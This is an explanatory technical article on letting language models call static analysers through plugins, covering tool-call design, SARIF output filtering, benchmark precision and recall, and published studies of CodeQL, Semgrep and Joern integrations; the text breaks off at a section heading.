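# Letting a language model call static analysers: plugin design, output filtering and reliability

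## Static analysers, language models and the plugin between them

A static analyser is a program that examines another program's code without running it, a process called static analysis. Developers use it to find defects before their software ships, such as null pointer dereferences, array indexes that run past the end, and paths by which untrusted input reaches a database query. Each finding the analyser reports is called an alert. Some alerts are false alarms, meaning that the code does not have the reported defect. People have long done the work of separating real defects from false alarms, which is called triage.

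Developers now give part of that work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can read code and comment on an alert, but it only produces text, so it cannot start an analyser itself. A plugin, which is ordinary software, starts the analyser when the model requests it and turns the report into text for the model. Reliability depends on all three parts, and the analyser itself makes mistakes.

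### What a static analyser does

Most analysers begin the way a compiler does. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes them as parsing the source code, building intermediate representations from it and searching those for defects. An abstract syntax tree records how statements and expressions nest. A control flow graph records which statement can follow which, and a data flow graph records where values travel. Analysers differ mostly in what they do with these structures.

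In its simplest use, Semgrep matches patterns. A rule looks like a fragment of code with blanks in it, and Semgrep reports every place in the program that fits. Semgrep can also track how data moves through a program, but its *Dataflow analysis engine overview* lists several limits. The basic engine analyses one function at a time, considers execution paths that can never happen, and does not track individual elements of arrays or other data structures. It also skips any language construct it does not support and continues without an error.

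GitHub's CodeQL turns a codebase into a database and runs queries over it. According to GitHub, the default set in version 2.26.1 has 497 security queries and covers 170 entries of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. Many of these queries track taint, which means they look for a path from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous with such data. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* uses the example `y = x + 1`. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, so it highlights `x` but not `y`. Taint tracking also follows `y`, because whoever controls `x` influences `y`.

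Joern merges a program's syntax tree, control flow and data dependences into a single graph, which users search by writing queries. For example, a query can start at every call that executes a command and follow the data edges backwards to a web request. The results depend heavily on the available queries. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four analysers on a Java benchmark. Joern, which had only seven detection functions in its default set for Java, found 8.2% of the vulnerabilities.

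Eva, a component of the Frama-C platform for C programs, uses a stricter method, sound abstract interpretation. For each variable at each point of the program, Eva computes a set, such as all integers from 0 to 10, that contains every value the variable could have there in any execution. It raises an alarm wherever the set includes a value that would cause an error. If Eva raises no alarms, the errors it checks for cannot happen within its model of the program. The other three tools do not offer this guarantee.

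The resulting set of possible values is often too wide. Suppose `x` lies between 0 and 10, the program copies `x` into `y`, and then it divides by `x - y + 1`. The divisor is always 1. An analysis that keeps only one interval per variable does not record that `x` and `y` are equal, so it computes a divisor between −9 and 11 and warns of a division by zero. More elaborate representations can record the relation, but they take more time and memory.

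Better engineering can reduce such errors but cannot eliminate them. If a division by zero were added to the end of a program that contains no other division, a perfect analyser would report it if and only if the original program finishes. The analyser could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. So every general-purpose analyser must miss some defects, raise some false alarms, or fail to give an answer for some programs. Sound tools raise false alarms rather than miss defects. According to Semgrep's documentation, its users should expect both.

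### A false alarm, line by line

The OWASP Benchmark is a suite of 2,740 small Java web programs, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit organisation. In 1,415 of them the makers planted a vulnerability; the other 1,325 are safe, though many look dangerous. BenchmarkTest00171 belongs to the safe group. It concerns command injection, in which an attacker's text ends up inside a command that the operating system executes. Xiong and Zhang use it as their opening example, and its core, with shorter names, is eight lines long:

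```java
1  String param = request.getHeader("BenchmarkTest00171");
2  param = URLDecoder.decode(param, "UTF-8");
3  HashMap map = new HashMap();
4  map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
5  map.put("keyB", param);
6  String bar = (String) map.get("keyA");
7  String cmd = "echo " + bar;
8  Runtime.getRuntime().exec(cmd);
```

Line 1 reads a header from a web request. The sender controls its content, so `param` is tainted, even after line 2 decodes it. Line 3 creates a map, a structure that stores values under keys. The program puts the harmless constant `a_Value` under `keyA` and the tainted text under `keyB`. Line 6 reads back the constant under `keyA`, so line 8 always executes `echo a_Value`, whatever the attacker sends. The public results page of ZAP, a scanner that attacks running web applications, also lists the case as not vulnerable, and ZAP correctly reported nothing.

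CodeQL reports that the "shell command line depends on a user-provided value", and Semgrep reports that untrusted input might end up in a command. Both go wrong between lines 5 and 6, where tainted data enters the map and some data leaves it, because neither analysis distinguishes the keys. Semgrep has a stated rule that it does not track individual elements. For CodeQL, GitHub's *Class DataFlow::MapValueContent*, from version 9.2.3 of the Java library, documents the class that represents a value inside a map. The class has a predicate for the value's type but none for its key, so taint stored under one key comes out under every other key.

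In February 2025 a user, KylerKatz (2025), opened a CodeQL issue titled *[Java] Dataflow through object*. The user's program stored a password in a map under one key and logged the value of a different key, a server address, but CodeQL reported a leaked password. A maintainer replied that this was a known problem resulting from the level of precision with which CodeQL tracks the contents of Java containers, and that the team had a solution in mind but no date for it.

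An analyser could avoid this false alarm despite Turing's theorem, because both keys are constants visible in the code and can be tracked. The developers chose a coarser analysis, which is faster and simpler, and put their effort elsewhere. A human reader sees within a minute that the tainted path is broken, and agents built on language models also resolve many such alerts.

Running a second analyser as a check would not have helped with this case, and it seldom helps on this benchmark. Xiong and Zhang found that CodeQL, Semgrep and a third analyser, SonarQube, all flagged the same 710 safe programs. Only 14 false alarms were unique to CodeQL and 11 to Semgrep. When tools share the same simplifications, their agreement is weak evidence that a defect is real.

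### The alert as a SARIF entry

Analysers can print their findings for people to read, but software that processes the findings needs a fixed format. The usual one is SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, a standard from 2020 that uses JSON, a common notation for structured data. The entry below follows GitHub's documentation of what CodeQL writes. It is an abridged reconstruction for the map example, with line numbers from the eight-line listing:

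```json
{
  "tool": { "driver": {
    "name": "CodeQL command-line toolchain",
    "rules": [ {
      "id": "java/command-line-injection",
      "shortDescription": { "text": "Uncontrolled command line" },
      "defaultConfiguration": { "enabled": true, "level": "error" }
    } ]
  } },
  "results": [ {
    "ruleId": "java/command-line-injection",
    "ruleIndex": 0,
    "message": { "text": "Command line depends on a user-provided value." },
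    "locations": [ { "physicalLocation": {
      "artifactLocation": { "uri": "BenchmarkTest00171.java" },
      "region": { "startLine": 8, "startColumn": 27, "endColumn": 30 }
    } } ],
    "codeFlows": [ "... steps through lines 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 ..." ]
  } ]
}
```

The `results` array holds the alerts, here only one. `ruleId` names the query that produced the alert, `message` describes the problem, and `locations` gives the file and the exact range of characters, here the argument `cmd` in line 8. `codeFlows` holds the taint flow step by step. In a real file each step is a nested object with its own location, which makes this the longest part of many entries. GitHub's *About SARIF output* specifies that `codeFlows` can appear only for queries that report paths, as the command-injection query does.

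Software that reads SARIF has to handle a lot of variation. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) gives a minimal example with the severity level in the result itself. CodeQL puts it in the rule, under `defaultConfiguration`, so a program that looks only in the result will miss it. CodeQL also omits `endLine` when it equals `startLine`, and `startColumn` when it is 1. By default, it merges results that share a location and a message into one entry, so there can be fewer entries than paths.

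Nothing in the entry shows that the alert is false. Lines 5 and 6 appear among the steps, but the two different keys are in the source code, which CodeQL includes only on request. The rule's general labels do not help either, because they describe the query as a whole and do not show whether a particular alert is true. GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line*, the reference page for the query, gives it a security severity of 9.8 and rates its precision as "high". On the benchmark, CodeQL flagged 82% of the safe command-injection programs, but those programs are deliberately tricky, so the precision rating may well hold for everyday code.

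### Tokens, tool calls and the two halves of a plugin

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one or a bracket. Software splits the input into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes which token is likely to come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats this until the output is complete. JSON tends to use many tokens for little content because its brackets, quotation marks and field names all count. The short entry above takes a few hundred tokens.

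The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, any source code, the analyser's report and the model's own output. The studies that Wang and colleagues surveyed used windows of 768 to 32,768 tokens. Of the three models that Gnieciak and Szandala tested in 2025, Mistral Large had a window of 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3 had 64,000 and GPT-4.1 had 1,047,576. A scan of a real project can return hundreds of alerts, all of which count towards the limit if they are passed to the model.

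Nothing in this procedure can execute a program. To run CodeQL, a computer has to create a database from the codebase, evaluate the queries against it and write a file to disk. A model can generate the text of the command that would start all this, and it can also generate text that looks like a CodeQL report when no analysis has taken place. Tool calls close the gap. A tool call is a structured request that the surrounding software carries out, and the exchange goes as follows:

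1. The host, meaning the application that operates the model, sends it the user's request and a description of each available tool: a name, a purpose and the parameters the tool accepts.
2. The model generates a request in an agreed format, for instance `{"tool": "run_codeql", "path": "src/", "suite": "java-security-extended"}`. At this point no analysis has started.
3. The host recognises the format, stops generating and passes the request to the plugin. The plugin starts the analyser as an ordinary process and waits for it to finish.
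4. The plugin returns a text, and the host appends it to the conversation.
5. The host sends the longer conversation back to the model, which generates either a further tool call or its answer.

A language model that works in this loop until it gives an answer is an agent. The model has no memory of earlier rounds beyond the text in the conversation, so a long report takes up space in every later round unless the host shortens or removes it.

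The plugin has two halves, which carry out steps 3 and 4 respectively. The *invocation wrapper* turns the model's request into a run of the analyser. For the request above, it would check that `src/` exists, build the database with one CodeQL command and run the chosen queries with another. The *response wrapper* parses, filters and rewrites the analyser's output before passing it to the model. For the map example, it might reduce the SARIF entry to two lines, one with the rule, message and location and one with the steps of the path, and then attach the eight lines of source code. The code gives the model enough information to notice the two keys. If the wrapper passed on only the message and line 8, the model would have to guess where `cmd` came from or make more tool calls to find out.

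Errors in the plugin's two halves produce different symptoms. If the invocation wrapper points CodeQL at the wrong folder, the report may come back empty, which is easy to mistake for a report on code with no defects. An error in the response wrapper can discard a real defect that the analyser reported, leaving no trace of it for the model or its user.

Each host once needed its own code for each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, replaced much of this code with a common standard. A plugin that follows the standard runs as a server. The host requests a list of the server's tools, with their names, descriptions and parameters, and then sends each tool call as a message in a fixed format. MCP defines how hosts and servers exchange requests and results, but not which alerts a result should contain or how much of each, so a fully compliant server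 can still return the whole SARIF file.

### Counting the errors

Four numbers describe how an analyser did on a benchmark with known answers. These are the counts for CodeQL on the OWASP Benchmark, worked out from the totals and percentages that Xiong and Zhang report:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs | 1,373 | 42 | 1,415 |
| Safe programs | 904 | 421 | 1,325 |

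*Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct, here 1,373 of 2,277 (60.3%). *Recall* is the share of real vulnerabilities that the analyser found, here 1,373 of 1,415 (97.0%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe programs that it flagged, here 904 of 1,325 (68.2%). People often confuse this rate with the share of alerts that are false, which is 904 of 2,277 (39.7%).

None of these means much alone, since a tool that flags everything has perfect recall. OWASP therefore scores a tool by subtracting its false-positive rate from its recall. CodeQL scores 28.8 out of 100 and Semgrep 15.6. SonarQube, which flagged nearly every program, and Joern, which flagged very few, both score 1.0, hardly better than chance.

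Precision also depends on how common defects are, so a figure measured on this benchmark does not carry over to a working codebase. About half the programs in this benchmark are vulnerable, a far higher share than in ordinary code. If only one program in a hundred were vulnerable, and CodeQL kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would fall from 60.3% to about 1.4%. The false-positive rate would probably be lower on code not written to fool an analyser, so the actual precision should be higher than 1.4%.

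Precision and recall are easy to misread in papers on triage, because some of them count the false alarm as the positive class. Recall is then the share of false alarms that the filter removed, and precision is the share of discarded alerts that were false alarms. Xiong and Zhang switch to this convention for their tests on real projects. One of those tests used 31 false alarms and 19 real defects. One combination of model and agent software discarded 12 of the false alarms and kept everything else, which gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 38.7%. With the real defect as the positive class, the same result has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Under the triage convention, precision below 100% means that the filter discarded real defects. At 80%, one in five of the discarded alerts was a real defect.

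## How a plugin lets the model start an analysis

The invocation wrapper's work is mostly routine. It checks the request, prepares the code, starts the analyser and stops it if it takes too long. Deciding how much of the analysis the model should specify is harder. In some plugins, the model writes a complete query in the analyser's language. In others, it fills in a few fields or picks from a list of ready-made analyses, and fixed code writes the query.

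### One call, step by step

Before the model can request an analysis, the host places a description of each tool in the prompt. The following is a made-up example for Joern, in the format that MCP prescribes:

```json
{
  "name": "trace_data_flow",
  "description": "List paths along which data can travel from
                  a source to a sink. Run create_session first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
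    "properties": {
      "session_id": { "type": "string" },
      "source": { "type": "string",
        "description": "Method that returns untrusted data" },
      "sink": { "type": "string",
        "description": "Method that is dangerous with such data" },
      "max_paths": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50 }
    },
    "required": ["session_id", "source", "sink"]
  }
}
```

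The model chooses between tools by their names and descriptions, so this description also mentions which tool has to run first. `inputSchema` lists the arguments with their types and limits, and `required` names those that the model cannot leave out. To look into the command-injection alert on BenchmarkTest00171, where a request header seemed to reach a command, the model could generate this call:

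```json
{
  "name": "trace_data_flow",
  "arguments": { "session_id": "a41f", "source": "getHeader",
                 "sink": "exec", "max_paths": 10 }
}
```

The wrapper first checks the call against the schema. If `sink` is missing or `max_paths` is 5,000, it rejects the call without starting Joern. The schema can't catch a misspelled name, though, because `getHeadr` is as valid a string as `getHeader`. Joern would find no call named `getHeadr` and return no paths, just as it would for safe code. The wrapper should therefore also check that the name occurs in the program.

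Fixed code in the wrapper then puts the arguments into a query template:

```scala
cpg.call.name("exec").argument
   .reachableByFlows(cpg.call.name("getHeader"))
```

Here `cpg` is Joern's graph of the program, and the query traces backwards from the arguments of `exec` to calls of `getHeader`. The wrapper also has to escape or reject quotation marks in the arguments it inserts into the template. Joern runs queries as Scala, a general-purpose programming language, so a crafted argument could otherwise break out of the template and run other code on the server.

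Joern has to build the graph before any of this works. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) describes codebadger, an open-source MCP server for Joern with a separate tool for this step. The model gives the tool a folder or repository address, and the server builds the graph, stores it and returns a session number for later calls. If the source code has not changed since the last session, the server reuses the stored graph. Very large programs remain a problem; a graph of the Linux kernel, for example, takes more memory than many machines have.

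Sometimes the preparation fails. In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to run CodeQL on Java projects with known vulnerabilities. They could build and use 111 of 120 cases from an earlier benchmark and 65 of 91 cases from 2025. Many of the older projects depended on outdated libraries.

A run also needs limits on time, memory and access. codebadger runs Joern in Docker containers, which separate it from the rest of the machine, and caps the number of paths that a taint analysis collects, since this number can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. When a run hits a limit, the wrapper has to report it. In the QLCoder evaluation, 9 of 24 queries from a rival system, IRIS, ran out of memory and were scored as having found nothing. That is fair for a benchmark, but if a plugin returned an empty list in the same situation, the model could not distinguish an unfinished analysis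 from one that found no problems.

The most useful error messages contain something the model can use in its next attempt. For the misspelt name above, the wrapper could return `No call to "getHeadr". Similar names: getHeader, getHeaders`. Two published systems do much the same. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool set for program repair that responds to a nonexistent reference with nearby ones that exist. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes MoCQ, which has a model write complete Joern queries. If the model writes `assignment` where Joern requires `<operator>.assignment`, MoCQ searches the list of valid names and suggests the right one.

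Li and colleagues also measured what happens without such feedback. They gave MoCQ 212 known vulnerabilities and up to 20 attempts at a query for each. With full feedback, it produced a query that detected the vulnerability in 77.4% of cases. The figure fell to 1.4% when they withheld syntax errors from the model, 4.7% when they withheld errors from running the query, and 5.2% when they withheld whether the query had found the vulnerability. These losses overlap because a query with a syntax error can't run, so it can't produce the other kinds of feedback.

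When a query runs but finds nothing, MoCQ splits it into blocks and gives the model a record of what each block matched. If a query looks for an assignment, then a property access, and then a data flow between them, the results might show that the first block matched nothing.

### How much the model should write

Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, compared three designs for putting a question in plain English to Joern:

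- **Full query.** The model writes the Joern query itself, with a syntax reference and worked examples in its prompt.
- **Structured fields.** The model fills in a JSON object, and fixed code turns it into a query. The object allows five types of query, ten output columns and three kinds of endpoint for a data flow.
- **Agent with tools.** The model has five tools, such as `find_calls` and `trace_data_flow`, and up to ten steps in which to call them and write an answer.

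Suppose the model has to trace how user input reaches the database query in a method called `processOrder`. With structured fields, it enters `data_flow` as the query type, a parameter of `processOrder` as the source and a call to `execute` as the sink. Filling in these fields still requires knowing that Java programs usually run database queries through a method called `execute`, but it doesn't require any Joern syntax.

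The benchmark had 20 tasks on two Java projects, Apache Commons Lang, a widely used utility library, and WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable web application. Seven tasks concerned the structure of the code, seven concerned data flow and six combined the two. Four open-weight models ran each task three times. In the two designs that produce a query, the model received an error message after a failed attempt and tried again, up to three attempts per run. An answer counted as correct if it matched the output of a query that Narasimhan had written by hand.

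| Model | Full query | Structured fields | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | **58.3%** | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | **55.0%** | not scored |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | **35.0%** | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | **35.0%** | 15.0% |

Narasimhan left out the agent runs of Llama 3.3 70B because 36 of the 60 failed for technical reasons. In some of the failed runs, the model wrote its tool calls in a notation that the host software did not accept.

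Between 98.3% and 100% of the queries that the models wrote themselves ran without an error, but at most 43.3% gave the right result. Retries cannot help much, because a query that runs but searches for the wrong thing produces no error message.

For Qwen 2.5 72B, nearly all of the gain from structured fields came from data-flow tasks, where the number of correct answers rose from 7 to 15 out of 21. It rose from 11 to 12 on structural tasks and stayed at 8 out of 18 on combined tasks. Data-flow questions suit structured fields because they mostly require naming a source and a sink.

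The small models often failed to produce valid JSON. Only 65.0% of the attempts by Qwen 2.5 7B and 53.3% of those by Llama 3.1 8B passed the checks and ran. Of the attempts that ran, 54% of Qwen's and 66% of Llama's were correct, about the same as for the large models, although the attempts that ran may have been on easier tasks. Software can force a model to follow a schema by excluding, at each step, every token that would break it. Narasimhan suggests this method as a remedy but did not use it.

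The agent performed worst and used the most tokens. With Qwen 2.5 72B, it used eight times as many tokens on average as the structured design, and 8 of 60 runs reached the ten-step limit without an answer. It sometimes drew wrong conclusions from a long, partly relevant list of results or kept gathering context. In a few runs, a tool returned the correct result but the model garbled it in the final answer. The structured design also solved every task that the agent solved.

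Narasimhan suggests that structured fields leave less room for error because they turn the job from writing code into something closer to classification, but presents this as an interpretation of the data that the experiment did not isolate. The suggested cause of the agent's 25% result is that errors accumulate over several steps, though the arithmetic is loose. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, so 90% accuracy per step would still give about 60% overall. A 25% result would require accuracy per step of only about 75%.

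The ranking should not be generalised, for several reasons. Narasimhan wrote both the benchmark tasks and the code that translates the JSON, so the code covers every task, but real users will ask questions for which the JSON has no field. The scoring was also harsher on the agent, whose written answer had to match Joern's output. A more lenient comparison raised its best score from 25.0% to 35.0%, still below both alternatives. The agent's last place is the result least likely to hold today, because all four models date from 2024 and newer ones handle long sequences of tool calls far better. The advantage of structured fields over full queries seems more likely to hold, at least for questions that the fields cover.

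Li and colleagues provide a partial check by testing CodeQL on 132 Java vulnerabilities, with and without IRIS, in which a model only labels a project's source and sink functions. CodeQL's own queries found 37 vulnerabilities without IRIS's labels and 68 with them. Queries written by MoCQ, using CodeQL's standard lists of sources and sinks, found 55, and adding IRIS's labels raised that to 82. So the labels helped more than the new queries did, even though the model contributed much less. However, the labels also added 70 false alarms to CodeQL's 254, while MoCQ's queries added only 2.

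### What it takes to write full queries

Despite these results, there are two reasons to let a model write queries. Fixed fields cover only the questions their designer foresaw, and a finished query can run on any number of programs without further use of the model. MoCQ spends about $36 on the model for each type of vulnerability. Of 343 vulnerabilities that MoCQ had not seen while writing its queries, the queries found 269, with 197 false alarms. Existing queries by human experts found 222, with 184 false alarms, and the two sets together found 292.

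Narasimhan cites MoCQ as a case in which the full query language overwhelmed the model. Joern's query language has 4,591 functions, and Li and colleagues had a model select the ones that matter for common tasks, which left 2,387. They then compared three prompts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MoCQ produced a working query for 9.9% of the 212 vulnerabilities with no description of the language, 50.0% with the full description and 77.4% with the reduced one.

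The experiment shows that the extra functions did harm, though "overwhelmed" is a little strong, since the full description was still five times better than none. The extra functions also added little that the model needed. Of 50 removed functions that the researchers inspected, 45 had an equivalent among those that remained. The queries were also worse with the full description. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.31, compared with 0.51 for the reduced description.

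QLCoder leaves the CodeQL language unchanged and gives the model tools to look things up. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, has to write a CodeQL query for one known vulnerability, given the public description and the patch. The query succeeds if it reports a path through the affected code in the vulnerable version and no such path in the patched version. The model has up to ten rounds, with up to 50 tool calls in each. Some tools search a database of CodeQL documentation, example queries and fragments of syntax trees. Others connect to CodeQL's language server, the kind of program that provides automatic completion and error marking in code editors. The model can use it to find out which names are valid at a certain position or what is wrong with a draft.

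During a round the model cannot compile or run its query. The developers allowed this at first, but the model overused these slow operations and performance got much worse. Now the surrounding software runs the query once at the end of each round, on both versions of the program, and returns the number of matches, examples of wrong ones and suggestions from a template. The developers also removed web search and reduced the number of tools. They started each round with a fresh conversation because long histories degraded the results. They report all of this as design experience, without measurements.

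QLCoder succeeded for 94 of 176 vulnerabilities (53.4%), taking an average of about an hour and $2.90 each. On a subset of 20 cases, the full system succeeded in 50%, compared with 25% without the language server, 20% without the documentation and 25% without the syntax-tree fragments. Claude Code, the agent software it runs on, succeeded in 10% when it had only the feedback at the end of each round. The three partial versions differ by at most one case, which is too little to rank them, but the drop from 50% to 10% is large.

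A language server helps the model with names and syntax, but it cannot determine whether a query describes the vulnerability. On another 20 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro with QLCoder's tools wrote queries that compiled in 75% of cases, but none succeeded. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting wrote queries that compiled in 80% of cases and succeeded in 20%.

The model sees the patch before it writes the query, so these success rates do not measure how well QLCoder finds unknown defects. The query is more like a precise description of one known bug, which developers can use to check that the bug does not return or to search for copies of it elsewhere. With one such query, Wang, Li and colleagues found two unknown bugs in other projects.

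### Ready-made tools

codebadger takes the opposite approach. Its tools have names such as `find_taint_flows`, `find_bounds_checks` and `get_program_slice`, and the server contains the Joern queries behind them. A program slice is the set of statements that can affect a chosen line. The server computes it by starting at that line and repeatedly adding the statements that supply its data or decide whether it runs. The model then has to read only this extract and not whole files.

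Lekssays reports three case studies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no benchmark. In the first, an agent reviewed memory safety in GGML, a numerical computing library with 8,667 methods, far too much code to read in full. The agent located 54 places where the library allocates memory and more than 300 risky operations, then traced the data from there. Its findings included a multiplication that could overflow and make a buffer too small.

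In the second study, the agent found a buffer overflow in an old version of libtiff, a library for reading images. It traced an unchecked offset through several functions and wrote a program that triggered the error, which a memory checker confirmed. The maintainers had fixed the bug in June 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the agent found it independently. In the third study, the agent received a bug report for libxml2, an XML library, and produced a correct patch on its first attempt.

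The case studies show that an agent can do useful work with such tools, but not how often it would fail or whether it would have done worse with an ordinary text search. The predefined tools also didn't cover everything the agent needed, and in two of the three studies it used codebadger's tool for raw Joern queries. Lekssays notes that the model still sometimes gets these queries wrong.

*ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026), a system that translates whole software projects from one programming language to another, relies on much lighter analysis. Earlier translation systems used analysers such as CodeQL to work out which parts of a project depend on which, and their developers had to write thousands of lines of code for each pair of languages. ReCodeAgent's agents use language servers, which already exist for most languages. These servers can find a name's definition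 and every place it occurs, and list the errors and warnings in a file. Two other tools return the project's folder structure and an outline of a single file. Only the outline tool needs new code for each language, about 300 to 350 lines.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCodeAgent translated 118 projects, and the translations passed 86.5% of 2,107 tests, compared with 25.7% for the earlier systems. Each of its four agents had a time limit of 5,000 seconds. Removing any one of the analysing, planning and validating agents lowered the pass rate by 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points. These comparisons measure the effect of dividing the work between agents, so it is still unclear how much the analysis tools contributed. The results suggest that a model can handle a large job without a deep analyser when it has tests to check its work, but security reviews seldom come with tests that would reveal a missed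 vulnerability.

Agents with deep analysers are still uncommon. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and recorded which tools the agents could use:

| Type of analyser | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Linters and pattern matchers | 15% |
| Binary analysis | 6% |
| Data-flow and taint analysis | 5% |
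| Formal verification | 5% |
| Symbolic execution | 2% |

Linters are simple checkers for suspicious code. Symbolic execution works out which inputs would make a program follow a particular path, and formal verification proves that a program has a stated property. Some papers appear in more than one row. The numbers are low partly because the review includes agents that attack live systems or sort through network alarms, and only a third of the papers had source code as an input. Even so, 19% of the agents could run shell commands and 17% could search code, so general-purpose tools were more common than taint analysis.

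### The standing cost of a tool

Every tool adds tokens to the prompt, even if the model never calls it. Sepidband and colleagues point out that the names, descriptions and schemas of MCP tools sit at the start of the prompt, which the model processes again at every step. The example schema above takes roughly 200 tokens, so it adds 10,000 over 50 steps. Thirty tools of the same size would add 300,000. Sepidband and colleagues describe a repair in which Claude Code took 50 steps and 2.70 million tokens, so thirty unused tools would have added about 11%. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but this doesn't reduce the number of tokens in the context window.

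A tool can make up for this if it saves enough steps. FlowPlan adds five tools to Claude Code, which the agent uses to plan a repair on a graph of the function and then check that the edited code matches the plan. With these tools, the agent needed 17 steps and 0.53 million tokens in the same example. Across three benchmarks and two models, FlowPlan used between about a third and 94% of the tokens that Claude Code used alone, with no significant change in the share of problems solved. Some of the saving probably comes from having the agent follow a fixed procedure, because the agent then spends less time rereading files and rerunning tests after an edit.

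Having many tools uses tokens and can also lead the model to pick the wrong one. QLCoder reports such mistakes with a large and varied set of tools, but gives no figures. A plugin for an analyser with hundreds of queries is therefore better off with one tool that takes the query's name as an argument than with a separate tool for each query.

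## How a plugin filters and rewrites the analyser's report

When the analyser finishes, the response wrapper turns its report into the text that the model reads. Most of this is routine data processing, but almost every step leaves something out, and a step that discards a real defect creates a suppressed bug.

### The algorithm, applied to one alert

Response wrappers differ in detail, but a fairly complete one has eight steps:

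```text
1  parse     read every alert in the SARIF file
2  exclude   set aside alerts in test files and generated files
3  merge     combine alerts that describe the same problem
4  select    keep the chosen rules and severity levels
5  attach    add the source code along each taint flow
6  write     turn each alert into a short record
7  limit     output the most severe records, up to a token budget
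8  store     save all the original alerts and tell the model
             how to request them
```

Generated files are source files that another program writes and developers do not edit by hand. Steps 2 to 4 usually need only the SARIF file, so the wrapper does them first and then reads source code only for the alerts that remain.

The analyser raises a false alarm in BenchmarkTest00171, the program that stores an attacker's text under one key of a map and reads a constant from another. Parsing the alarm's SARIF entry gives the rule and its severity, the message, the position in line 8 and the path through lines 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

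The parser can safely skip some fields. For example, since GitHub's *CodeQL 2.23.1* (2025), CodeQL also lists sources and sinks under `relatedLocations`, although the path already contains them. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.17.5* (2024) switched to a minified format, so the parser has few line breaks and little indentation to remove. One SARIF file can hold several runs of an analyser, and a parser that reads only the first run misses the alerts in the others, which may include real bugs.

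To exclude test files from a Java project, it is safer to filter out only the folder `src/test`, where build tools expect to find tests, than every file with "test" in its name. The file name rule would remove the false alert in `BenchmarkTest00171.java`, but it would also remove every alert about a real vulnerability in the benchmark, because all 2,740 programs have names of this form.

Even careful filtering rules can remove correct warnings. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects and added filters to the ten queries with the most false alarms. Their filter for tests, examples, demos and generated code removed 1,620 of 20,000 results (8.1%), including some that matched a known vulnerability.

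CodeQL reports the map example once, so the plugin has nothing to merge unless it also runs Semgrep, which flags the same program under a different rule name. Dropping paths at this step can hide a vulnerability, because one alert can contain several paths to the same sink. Sajadi and colleagues counted 52,024 paths and single locations behind 19,456 false alarms. Suppose another branch of the program put the request header straight into `cmd`. CodeQL could list both paths under one alert, and a wrapper that kept only the first might show the model the harmless path through the map. The model would correctly judge that path safe and miss the real vulnerability. The wrapper should therefore keep paths that run through different code, or at least state how many it left out.

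The map example also passes the selection by severity, since its rule has a score of 9.8 out of 10. Selecting by rule can shrink a report a lot. In the data from Sajadi and colleagues, two rules about log files, one for user input and one for sensitive data, produced 75% of the false alarms. Switching both off would have removed none of the 56 results that matched a known vulnerability. This is only weak evidence that switching them off is safe, because the dataset had no vulnerabilities that the first rule could have found and only three for the second, all of which CodeQL missed.

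Datadog's local scanning server reports only alerts at or above a minimum severity, which is "low" by default. It also leaves out alerts that developers have silenced with markers in the source code. This respects their earlier decisions, but the code may have changed since then. Xiong and Zhang cite research in which 50.8% of such markers no longer silenced any alert but could still hide a future vulnerability.

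Next, the wrapper attaches the source code. If it copies only the lines on CodeQL's path, it omits line 4, where the program stores the constant under `keyA`. The model would see that the program writes to one key and reads another, but not what the second key contains. Adding the lines between the steps solves this, but would not be enough if the program called a helper method between lines 5 and 6 that copied the attacker's text to `keyA`. The alert would then be real, but CodeQL's path might not pass through the helper, because CodeQL does not distinguish the keys. An excerpt without the helper's code would make the program look safe.

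The finished record could look like this, followed by the eight lines of code:

```text
[1] java/command-line-injection | error | BenchmarkTest00171.java:8
Command line depends on a user-provided value.
Path 1 of 1: 1 getHeader > 2 decode > 5 put > 6 get > 7 > 8 exec
```

The plugin has removed the column numbers, the rule's general description and the nested objects for each step, none of which would help the model with this alert. Column numbers matter in other cases, such as when one line contains two calls and only one is dangerous.

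With a budget of 2,000 tokens and about 60 tokens per record, the wrapper can output 33 records if they contain no code. If there are 43 alerts, ten remain in storage. Sorting by severity makes these the ten with the lowest ratings, though any of them could be a real defect. The wrapper should end its output with a line such as `33 of 43 alerts shown; call get_alerts(start=34) for the rest`. Without it, the model has no indication that the list is incomplete. The line should also give the number of alerts that each earlier step removed.

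### How many tokens the wrapper saves

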